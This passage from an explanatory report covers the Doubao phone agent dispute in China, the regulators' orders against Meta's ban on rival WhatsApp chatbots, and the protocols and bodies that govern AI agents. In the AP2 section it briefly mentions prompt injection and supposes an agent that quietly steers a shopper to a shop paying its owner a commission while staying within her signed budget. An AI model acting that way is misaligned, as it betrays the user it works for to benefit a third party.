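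If the phone's owner asks for the cheapest running shoes in size 40, the assistant opens Taobao, reads the screen as a picture, finds the search box, taps it and types. It reads the results, then does the same in JD.com. Android, the phone's operating system, normally stops one app from pressing buttons in another. *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 数智前线, explains that ZTE gave the assistant a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which let it simulate the owner's taps.

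The assistant reads the screen and uses the buttons Taobao has already built for people, so it needs no help from Taobao. The usual alternative is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, but the app's developer has to provide it and can decide what it offers. Reading the screen works with almost any app, but it uses more computing power, and small text, pop-ups and slow pages can cause the model to make mistakes. Engineers at Ctrip, a travel company, found that general models often failed at long tasks, such as getting from the home page to a hotel booking form.

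ByteDance needed a phone maker because it doesn't have its own phone operating system. Larger manufacturers' assistants have similar permissions but had used them more cautiously. Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thinks ZTE was willing to go further because the partnership could help it catch up with bigger brands. Most Android phone makers also earn money from internet companies, for example by preinstalling their apps, so they have reason not to upset those companies.

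### Five days in December

The trouble began with WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, reported that when people used the assistant to run WeChat, the app showed a warning about an abnormal "login environment" and forcibly logged them out. Other apps, including Agricultural Bank of China's, reportedly blocked the assistant too. Taobao and the payment app Alipay also restricted the phone, according to Sacks (2026) in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*.

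WeChat said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered its existing security controls. According to Sacks, the banks had trouble because they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December, according to *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026), a day-by-day account of the dispute. Two days later the company announced limits on the assistant's use of financial apps and some games, and on "incentive farming", or collecting the rewards that apps offer for activity. TMTPost (2025) reported that ByteDance said it was talking to app developers and wanted clear rules rather than blanket restrictions.

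WeChat's explanation is plausible, because security software often checks for taps that no human made. In September 2026, Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, also warned people who had bought ByteDance's second phone about their "device environment" and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant hadn't touched the game. By 2 October many owners could play again, but nobody has confirmed the cause. A technology blogger suggested that the game's security software may react to the phone's ability to read the screen, even when the AI features are turned off.

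But an automatic block can still suit the company that runs it. Tencent decided to exclude Doubao in October, though its December block may not have been deliberate.

### Asking first

ByteDance launched a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, with control of other apps still in beta, as TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reported. The first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules that lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps.

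A developer can refuse all automation or restrict particular pages and actions. For example, a shop could let the assistant search for shoes but not open the payment page. According to 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), a republished report from the Shanghai newspaper The Paper, the phone's system is supposed to identify the agent before each action and check the developer's policy, the user's permission and its own security rules. It then allows or blocks the action and records the result. The operating system enforces these rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on the AI model following them.

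This could solve the problem that Amazon and Perplexity argued about, since Taobao would not have to recognise the agent to keep it out. However, Taobao would have to trust a system that ByteDance designed with its phone-making partner.

During a 30-day consultation period ending on 14 October, the protocol allowed the assistant to operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. Afterwards, ByteDance would gradually give the assistant access to every app whose developer had not refused, in an order based on risk. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promised to respond within three working days.

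ByteDance published the list of apps that had refused the Doubao phone on 14 October. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counted 151 apps, while 钛媒体's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？*, published on TMTPost's Chinese site, counted 155, probably because they used the list at different times. 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, reported 151 at 11:18 that morning, and other newspapers reported 153 in the afternoon. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), from the technology site GeekPark, confirms that ByteDance updated the list during the day and ended with 155. The number of Tencent apps on the list rose from 65 to 66, and the added app was probably WorkBuddy.

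The final list that day looked like this:

| Company and its affiliates | Apps refusing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings, the AI assistant Yuanbao |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the AI assistant Qwen |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | 14 | Kuaishou, the AI video tool Kling |
| Meituan (food delivery and local services) | 11 | Meituan |
| Ezviz (home security) | 7 | Ezviz |
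| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Didi, two large banks |

Even 155 was a minimum, because ByteDance marked the Tencent and Alibaba entries "including but not limited to". By 22 October the list had grown to 166, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026). That report counted 22 new apps since the version with 151, but the total rose by only 15, probably because ByteDance had merged the separate finance apps into one category. ByteDance also began restricting all financial apps itself, whether or not their developers had refused.

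People can still install the apps that refuse the assistant and use them by hand. The assistant is most reliable in ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps, and it works in a few others. One owner told TMTPost that the assistant could take an itinerary from a document, look for flights and hotels in Ctrip's app, and compare prices on JD.com before leaving him to pay.

Someone who asks the Doubao phone for the cheapest running shoes gets a comparison without Taobao or Pinduoduo. It may still include Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where ByteDance runs its own shopping business. ByteDance can benefit without ranking its own shop first, because its largest competitors have removed themselves from the search.

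### WeChat's own assistant

Tencent wants an AI assistant to do many of the same things. In June 2026 it began testing one called Xiaowei inside WeChat. When a user asks for an iced Americano, Xiaowei opens the ordering page of a chain such as Luckin or Starbucks and selects the drink. The user then confirms the order and pays manually.

Xiaowei works through mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat. WeChat already has millions of them, including ones for taxis and government services. Both the user and the mini-program's developer have to agree before Xiaowei can use one. A developer with a simple mini-program can turn on access in its settings without writing any code. Developers of more complicated services, such as shopping or medicine, can apply to build an interface and choose which functions it offers. 数智前线 reported that the first 13 companies to test the system included JD.com,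 Meituan, Ctrip and KFC.

Meituan therefore agreed to work with Tencent's assistant but refused ByteDance's. Its reason may have been security, because Meituan can inspect a request sent through its own interface more easily than a simulated tap. It may also have wanted orders from WeChat's users, who far outnumber those of ByteDance's phone. Nubia said the NaviX Ultra's first sales passed 100 million yuan within a second, but that is only about 17,000 phones at the starting price. Nubia had released no further sales figures by mid-October.

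WeChat is also opening some functions to other companies' assistants. *微信、支付宝会给豆包手机“开门”吗？*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese site 钛媒体, describes WeChat's work with Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, OPPO and vivo. With the user's permission, a phone's assistant can ask WeChat to send a message or start a call, and WeChat's own agent carries out the request. Alipay has a similar arrangement with StepFun, an AI company with its own phone. The companies behind both apps will accept requests from an outside agent but want to carry them out themselves.

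### Protecting customers or protecting revenue?

The security case against the Doubao phone is strong. An agent that reads the screen can see bank balances, private messages and photographs of people who never agreed to share them. Sacks describes a viral video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. According to a ByteDance white paper translated in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), the phone processes sensitive data in protected hardware. That might keep the data from outsiders, but it doesn't help a bank determine whether its customer or the agent approved a transfer.

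It is also unclear who should pay for a mistake. If the assistant sends money to the wrong person, the bank could blame ByteDance, which could blame the customer for approving the task. GeekPark found no settled industry standard for dividing responsibility among the AI company, the app and the user.

Some of the refusals fit this explanation especially well. Ezviz makes home security cameras. The apps that joined the list by 22 October included those of Hikvision, another camera maker, and Roborock, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. These companies probably care less about advertising than about giving outside software a view into customers' homes. ByteDance's own decision to restrict all financial apps also suggests that the risk with those apps is real.

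As with Amazon, the commercial explanation is that shopping through an outside agent makes a platform's advertising less valuable. Alibaba earned about 344 billion yuan in its 2025 financial year from "customer management", which is largely what merchants pay to be seen on its shopping sites.

Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, says that if a user asks Doubao to buy something from JD.com, the assistant only saves the user time. But if the user doesn't name a shop, the assistant decides whether JD.com or Taobao gets the order, and the shops' advertising loses much of its value. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks a food delivery company in this position could end up only organising couriers.

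Alibaba's behaviour fits the commercial explanation. It refused Doubao access to 23 apps, but its own assistant, Qwen, can order through Taobao's rapid delivery service. Alibaba can supervise Qwen more closely, so the difference doesn't prove a commercial motive. But it means Alibaba objects to who controls the agent, and perhaps to how it works, rather than to AI placing orders at all.

The refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi, two competing AI assistants, are harder to explain by concern about fraud. Their users' conversations can be private, but a mistaken tap in a chatbot is less dangerous than in a banking app. They also have a clear reason not to let ByteDance's assistant come between them and their users. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) also interprets these refusals as a contest over control. These explanations are uncertain because the published list doesn't include reasons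 for the refusals.

JD.com, Ctrip and the video site Bilibili had not refused the phone by 14 October. JD.com handles payments and personal data much as Taobao does, so security alone doesn't explain why the two chose differently. GeekPark suggests that apps refuse when they depend on people browsing their own pages, and are more open when they mainly want orders from outside the app. This also fits the argument that platforms that depend on attention have to resist agents, although JD.com sells advertising too.

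Absence from the list is weak evidence of support, however. Baidu had reportedly not blocked the first phone, but its map app was on the October list. The video service Mango TV was absent on 14 October but had joined by 22 October. Most large state-owned banks were absent, though they surely worry about fraud. They may have seen no need to refuse, since ByteDance had limited the assistant's use of financial apps since December.

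Security and competition are probably both motives. Security seems to matter most for cameras and banks, and competition for chatbots. Taobao and WeChat have strong reasons of both kinds. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake", which can be true even if the phone is also unsafe.

ByteDance would face the same problem if its assistant succeeded. Douyin makes money from people watching videos and advertisements, and an assistant that picked the videos or did the shopping would reduce the time they spend watching. ByteDance could make up some of the loss through commissions on orders, but Alibaba could do the same.

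### What developers' consent can and cannot fix

Requiring a developer's consent solves part of the security problem. A bank that builds an interface for agents can make them identify themselves, limit what they see and ask the customer to approve each payment. It can also agree in advance who pays when something goes wrong.

Relying on developers' consent also makes an assistant less useful. StepFun released an early version of its phone, the STEPX Neo, two days before ByteDance published its list. The phone's assistant doesn't read the screen or simulate taps, and uses only the functions that developers open to it. Nearly 100 companies agreed to take part, including Alipay, Meituan and Didi, which had all refused ByteDance's approach. This gave StepFun access to more of the important apps than ByteDance had, but Meituan opened only its errand service, not its food delivery, and WeChat did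 not join.

Even an agreed connection to an assistant can be unattractive for a small developer. Qu Zhangcai, founder of the poetry app Xichuangzhu, gave Apple's and Huawei's assistants only a basic connection that sends users to the app. If people never open the app, he gets no traffic, and each request from an assistant uses his computing power. SMU professor Pradeep Reddy Varakantham suggests that apps could charge for their interfaces and share revenue with the agents. That would help a developer like Qu if the company behind the assistant needed his poems enough to pay, but it would also give the largest apps a new source of income.

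The more serious weakness is that requiring developers' consent gives a dominant app a veto. A phone without WeChat is of little use to most people in China, so Tencent can refuse an assistant and lose almost nothing. Under SAEP, the user's wishes don't override that refusal, whereas the American appeals court gave great weight to the shopper's choice in Perplexity's case. A developer that refuses also doesn't have to give a reason or offer the agent a safer way to access the app.

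An assistant's owner can still steer users even when companies have consented to its use. Luckin and Starbucks can both agree to work with Tencent's Xiaowei, but the assistant still has to choose one when somebody asks for coffee without naming a shop. If one of them suspected bias, leaving would be risky because the other would probably get its orders.

A rule could weaken the veto by letting apps set security conditions but requiring them to apply the same conditions to every agent, including their own. Alibaba could then require Doubao to identify itself and leave payment to the user, but would have to admit Doubao if it complied. Regulators would need to check that the conditions weren't designed so that only Qwen could meet them, which could be as difficult as checking the ranking formulas of airline booking systems.

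Chinese regulators seem to want agents to be both more open and more tightly controlled. When Sacks visited Beijing soon after the first phone's release, industry contacts told her officials were watching how people used it before deciding how to intervene. In May 2026 three government bodies called for better management of agents' permissions, as 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) notes. In June the market regulator, which also enforces competition law, complained that incompatible interfaces were creating "agent islands". Common interfaces would make it easier for Doubao to connect to Taobao safely, but Taobao's owner, Alibaba, could still refuse unless the government required it to allow the connection.

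## WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Some governments have already required a dominant app to allow outside assistants. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp, its messaging app, while keeping its own assistant there. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union each told Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants or to reopen it, before deciding whether the ban was illegal. Meta then tried charging for access, and the dispute shifted to the price.

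### An assistant in the contact list

Businesses connect their computer systems to WhatsApp through an interface, the WhatsApp Business API. An airline can use it to answer questions about luggage, for example. AI companies used it to turn their assistants into WhatsApp contacts. Someone who wanted advice on running shoes could message ChatGPT as she would message a friend. WhatsApp passed her question to OpenAI and delivered the reply that OpenAI's model wrote.

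This cost the AI companies almost nothing in fees. Gomes (2026), in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, describes how Meta explained its prices to Brazil's competition authority, CADE. Meta charges businesses for advertising, payment requests and login codes, but not for customer service. When a customer writes first, the business can reply free of charge until 24 hours after the customer's latest message. Meta offers this because it expects the same businesses to send paid messages too. But people nearly always write to an assistant first, so its replies were free.

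Some small companies relied heavily on this route. Luzia and Zapia, whose assistants manage diaries and transcribe conversations, told CADE that WhatsApp was the main way Brazilians reached them. More than 150 million people in Brazil use the app. OpenAI depended on WhatsApp much less. It said in October 2025 that more than 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp; about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

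Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating this in July 2025 as suspected tying, which means using a product people already depend on to push a second one on them.

The new terms of 15 October went further and banned AI companies from the interface when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about luggage, but ChatGPT was banned. Verdict reported that the ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on WhatsApp. The terms also let Meta, which has a competing assistant, decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as primary, including whether a travel agency's assistant would break the rule if it started planning whole holidays.

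### Acting before a final decision

Competition investigations can take years. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took more than six years to decide its case about how Google's search engine treated price-comparison sites. An authority can impose a temporary order, called an interim measure, while it investigates.

To impose an interim order, the Commission must show that a company has "at first sight" broken competition law, and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. Brazil's test is similar but easier to meet, because the harm need only be difficult to repair. The Brazilian authority also considers whether the order itself would do damage.

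Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that without quick action the market for assistants could tip towards one company, as other digital markets had. If Meta AI were the only assistant in WhatsApp for three years, it would accumulate people's history and learn from their questions. Rivals might close before a final ruling could reopen WhatsApp to them.

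This argument is convincing for Luzia but less so for OpenAI, which has many users elsewhere. People can also switch assistants fairly easily. The Commission therefore has a better case that Meta's ban could permanently remove small competitors than that it would leave Europe with only one assistant.

The three authorities acted at very different speeds:

| Authority | Case against the new terms began | Interim order | Time taken |
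|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 25 November 2025 | 22 December 2025 | 27 days |
| Brazil | 21 November 2025, when Luzia and Zapia complained | 12 January 2026 | 52 days |
| European Union | 4 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 187 days |

Italy's AGCM said in *Meta AI* (2025) that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position by limiting competitors' access to the market and technical development, harming consumers. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta then exempted people with Italian phone numbers from its ban on rival chatbots. When the ban took full effect in January, a rival assistant could still answer someone with an Italian number but not someone with a French one.

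CADE's investigators threatened Meta with a fine of 250,000 reais a day. A federal court soon suspended their order at Meta's request, but on 3 March a judge reversed the suspension, deferring to CADE's expertise. The next day CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's appeal, as CADE announced.

The Commission was slower mainly because of its procedure. It largely follows the same steps for a temporary order as for a final decision, according to *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Meta could inspect the file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The Commission had last used its power to issue temporary orders in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. In February 2026 the law firm expected the Commission to propose a reform later that year, perhaps with fewer steps. Shorter procedures would help small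 competitors survive but give a company less time to show that an order was mistaken.

### From a ban to a fee

On 4 March 2026, the day it lost its appeal in Brazil, Meta announced that it would readmit competing assistants in Europe for a fee. It had already introduced charges in Italy. In Brazil the price was $0.0625 for each ordinary reply, according to Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil*. At that rate, an assistant's owner would pay about $19 a month for a user who receives ten replies a day, and a free service would struggle to earn that back.

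Meta told CADE that the order prohibited it from excluding rival assistants, not from charging them, and that its fee was commercially reasonable. CADE's tribunal disagreed in April, reasoning that the assistants had operated without this charge before the order, so restoring competition meant restoring free access. The commissioner handling the case linked the fee to "constructive refusal to deal", in which a company offers terms so expensive that they amount to a refusal. The tribunal kept the daily fine in place until Meta fully complied.

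The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view on 15 April, according to its *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. It also extended its investigation to Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported that the Italian authority closed its own case in June because it no longer had jurisdiction.

Meta offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). This did not satisfy the Commission, which on 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

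The size of the penalties may affect how seriously Meta takes each order. Brazil's daily fine is roughly $50,000. The Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys. With Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, that would be up to about $27 million a day. The Commission can also impose a separate fine of up to 10% of annual turnover.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order. In early December 2026 the order was apparently still in force, with the appeal and the main investigation both unfinished. No authority had yet made a final ruling that the ban was illegal.

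### Was Meta's explanation good enough?

Meta first argued that chatbots put more traffic on its systems than it had planned for and that their users needed constant support. CADE's investigators replied that excluding every competitor seemed disproportionate when Meta would continue to offer its own assistant. They asked whether a milder step would work, such as limiting how many messages each assistant sent. The tribunal later concluded that keeping the old terms temporarily would not seriously harm Meta.

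Meta's offer of paid access weakens this argument. If the traffic threatened WhatsApp's service, Meta would presumably have capped it as well as charging for it. A fee could pay for more capacity, but then its size should be related to the cost of that capacity.

Meta's better argument was that AI companies were using the interface for a purpose Meta had never intended. Meta made customer service messages free to attract businesses that would also buy other messages, but the assistants used almost only the free ones. Meta could reasonably object to this, but that justifies charging AI companies a reasonable price, not banning them while Meta launches its own assistant.

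After the June order, Meta complained that OpenAI and other large companies could now use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Those companies, however, pay for advertising and other messages, and they also get free customer service replies. Meta is right that the order helps large AI companies as well as small ones. A fee based on cost might be fairer in the long run, but calculating it would take time, which an interim measure is meant to save.

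Ribera said the fee was "not economically sustainable" for competitors but gave no figures when she announced the order. The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure and the fee. It also rejected Meta's argument that assistants didn't need WhatsApp because people could reach them through their own apps and websites.

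That third argument would once have been stronger. EU courts have traditionally been reluctant to make a dominant company share something it built for itself, unless competitors can't do without it. But in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on Google's refusal to admit an app for finding electric-car chargers to Android Auto, its system for car screens. It held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, provided the dominant company had developed the platform for others to use.

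The Commission described WhatsApp's interface in similar terms, as infrastructure that Meta had developed for third parties and previously opened to them. Because Meta's earlier openness counts against it, a company that wants to avoid such a case might never open its app to outside developers. Tencent, which opens WeChat only to agents it has approved, would be harder to challenge on this ground.

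The June order also leaves Meta AI with an advantage. It restores the conditions of early October 2025, when Meta AI already had its blue circle and competitors had to persuade people to add them as contacts. To remove this advantage, an authority would have to regulate how WhatsApp presents assistants, which is more like the old fight over airline displays than a dispute about access.

### Rules that apply in advance

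Competition law usually requires an authority to prove that a company is dominant and has abused its position. Gatekeeper rules instead give large digital companies ongoing duties, so an authority doesn't have to prove dominance and abuse each time. The EU's version is the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

WhatsApp is already a gatekeeper service under the DMA and has to let other messaging apps exchange messages with it. But that duty covers messages between people and doesn't clearly require WhatsApp to admit AI assistants. This may be why the Commission used competition law instead.

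The DMA can also apply to assistants themselves, because it lists "virtual assistants" among the services it covers. The duties begin only once the Commission designates a particular company's service, and at the start of 2026 it had not designated any AI assistant. That January it began specifying how Google should give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. This measure protects assistants from the owner of an operating system, but it would not stop a popular assistant from mistreating the shops that depend on it, the other danger Bostoen and Krämer identified.

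Brazil may soon have its own gatekeeper rules. A government bill would give CADE new powers to regulate and supervise large technology companies. Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs* (2026) reported in October that the bill faced resistance from the United States, and that its supporters wanted a vote by December because a more right-wing Congress might block it the following year. The lower house has since passed the bill, according to Magalhães's *PL das big techs* (2026), and the Senate still has to vote.

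### American companies on both sides

Officials in Rome, Brasília and Brussels were able to set terms for Meta, a company based in California, because it wants to keep its users in their countries. Each authority's power applied only within its own territory, however. By exempting Italian phone numbers, Meta could obey one regulator without changing the service elsewhere. By contrast, the US order against Anthropic in June 2026 ended up affecting customers worldwide.

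The US government objects to this kind of regulation more generally. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including its treatment of digital services. On 16 December 2025, twelve days after the Commission opened its WhatsApp case, the same office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Spotify and the French AI company Mistral among the possible targets. It was objecting to EU digital regulation as a whole, not to the WhatsApp case. The following February, Bloomberg's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) said the case could add to the tension.

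Ribera denied that the order was protectionist, and pointed out that half of the complainants were American AI companies. She also said it would help to safeguard Europe's "strategic autonomy", a phrase that critics in Washington could quote against her. But the order lets American assistants onto WhatsApp on the same terms as European ones, so it doesn't shift control of WhatsApp from the United States to Europe. If the Commission withdrew the order because of American tariffs, that would benefit Meta but harm other American companies.

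Punishing Mistral would be more dangerous, because the EU might restrict American assistants in return. Retaliation would turn a dispute about one company's messaging app into a contest between the two governments over whose assistants Europeans and Americans can use.

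## Protocols for agents and who writes them

When a regulator orders WhatsApp to admit an assistant, the two programs still need a shared format for requests and replies. Since November 2024, American companies have published five important protocols for AI agents, and in May 2026 the Chinese government announced plans for its own standards. Open protocols could stop any one company from controlling how agents deal with each other, but they could also shift that control to whoever identifies the agents, lists them or processes their payments.

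### Five protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A shop can use it to describe a stock-checking tool once, and any agent that supports MCP can then use the tool. With a shared format, ten agents and ten shops need only 20 pieces of software, one for each, instead of the 100 separate connections they might otherwise need.

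Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different companies assign each other tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). A shopper's agent could find a courier's agent this way and ask for delivery by Friday. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the cards, which makes it harder to impersonate the courier.

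The other three protocols are for buying things. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a way to prove that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent searches a catalogue or fills a basket, so it needs a commerce protocol alongside it. OpenAI and Stripe released one the same month, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Fortune (2025) reported that ACP powered Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that started with American sellers on Etsy. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart.

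| Protocol | What it handles | Who began it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent using tools and data | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | Agents giving each other work | Google | Agentic AI Foundation |
| AP2 | Proof that a customer authorised a purchase | Google | FIDO Alliance |
| UCP | Search, basket, checkout and after-sales support | Google and retailers | Its own council |
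| ACP | Basket, checkout and delivery | OpenAI and Stripe | Its founding companies |

Google's protocol, UCP, competes with OpenAI's, ACP, but some companies support both. Stripe and Meta joined UCP's technical council in April 2026, and the payments vendor xpay lists both companies among ACP's founding maintainers in *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Nobody knows which protocol will last, and supporting both is a low-effort way to prepare for either outcome. OpenAI's Instant Checkout did not do well. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that news of its closure broke in March 2026, and that most shops with apps in ChatGPT send customers to their own sites to pay.

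### Buying the shoes with AP2

Suppose the shoes cost €130, and the shopper tells her agent to buy them if the price falls below €120 this week. She won't be there to approve the purchase, so the shop and her bank need proof that she agreed to it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides it with digital signatures, which let anyone check who approved a document and whether somebody has changed it since. The purchase works like this:

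1. The agent drafts two authorisations, called mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate sets her budget and the card to use.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows her both drafts. It must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, so that a manipulated agent can't change what she sees. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates. Each one includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
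3. Two days later the price drops to €115. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the order.
4. The agent writes final versions of both mandates for this order and signs them. They contain a hash of the shop's description, which is a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks them against the shopper's limits and returns a token that can pay only for this order.
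6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the order meets her conditions, and its payment processor checks the payment mandates before charging the card.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the shopper is available when the basket is ready, she can approve the final versions herself. A shop can also require her approval when it isn't sure it can meet her conditions.

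If she says she never agreed to buy the blue pair, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the hash and check that they all refer to the same order. The records would show which colours she approved, what the shop offered and whether the payment went through, but not what was in the box.

AP2 also doesn't specify who should bear the loss, how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them. Under the specification, the agent or the shop may be able to produce the checkout records, and the agent, the credential provider, the card network or the processor may be able to produce the payment records. The shopper isn't listed as a source for either, so if her complaint is about the agent, she may have to ask the agent's provider for the evidence.

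### What the signatures leave open

A valid signature proves that a purchase stayed within the shopper's limits, but not that it was a good choice. The agent drafts the list of acceptable shops before the shopper sees it, so it could leave out a shop that sells the same shoes for €90 and pay €115 elsewhere, and every check would still pass.

AP2's documentation assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so the protocol aims to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. This is a sensible defence against thieves, who might otherwise empty a customer's account. It offers much less protection when the agent's owner earns a commission from one shop and steers customers there, because a customer could pay €25 more than necessary and still be within the budget she signed.

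Trust in the signature also depends on who vouches for the shopper. Under one of AP2's models, an issuer that the shop trusts, perhaps her bank, gives her a digital credential that she can use with many agents. Under the other, the shop trusts the company that provides her agent. This is simpler, but each shop must decide which providers to trust, and it will probably approve OpenAI or Google before a developer it has never heard of. AP2 leaves the question of whether a shop accepts only certain agents to the commerce protocol, so Amazon could adopt AP2 in full and still refuse to serve Meta's Muse.

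AP2 limits what some companies can observe. The shop's mandate lists the goods, and the credential provider's contains the payment details. But the agent handles both, and one company may perform several or all of the roles. A shop that processes its own payments could learn that the shopper would have paid €120, but only after offering her the shoes for €115.

Card networks and banks gain information too. PayPal explains that the payment mandate shows them that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. They can use this to catch fraud, but they could also use it to charge more for agents' purchases or to decline them. The specification has no rules on fees.

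A shopper may find it harder to cancel a mandate than to sign one. The protocol's documentation recommends, but does not require, that mandates expire as soon as the task allows and that agents offer a way to manage active ones. The specification does not cover cancelling through a separate wallet app. A card network can decline the payment regardless of what the shopper signed, and a government with authority over the network can order it to, much as governments used SWIFT against Iran.

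### Who votes

In December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave MCP to the new body. Google had already donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, and A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By then the Agentic AI Foundation had about 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch.

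Members of the Agentic AI Foundation do not have equal power. Each of the eight Platinum members pays $350,000 and gets a guaranteed board seat. These members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them American, and no Platinum places are left. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. Approved charities, universities and government bodies can join for free as Associate members, but they cannot vote.

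The Platinum members also appointed one representative each to the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Neither body writes MCP itself, because each project has its own rules for making changes. The eight companies mostly have power over money, strategy and which protocols the foundation adopts. Their power could matter a great deal if a competing protocol applied to join.

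Huawei and Lenovo became Gold members in February 2026, and Alibaba followed in August. They can chair working groups and propose a candidate for the shared seat, but none has a guaranteed vote on the board. Membership gives them influence over technical work and early notice of changes, which is useful to companies that have to build products around those changes.

Companies can use the protocols without joining the foundation. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, its phone assistant, to work with other companies' apps. WeChat's connections to Huawei's and other phone makers' assistants also use A2A. A published protocol is also harder to take away than a model running on an American company's servers. If the US government forced Huawei out of the foundation, Huawei could keep using and developing the version it had, though its agents might gradually become incompatible with everyone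 else's.

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to a different organisation, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing payment standards, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the one on identifying agents. Card companies know more about payment fraud than almost anyone else, but they also have an interest in agents continuing to pay by card.

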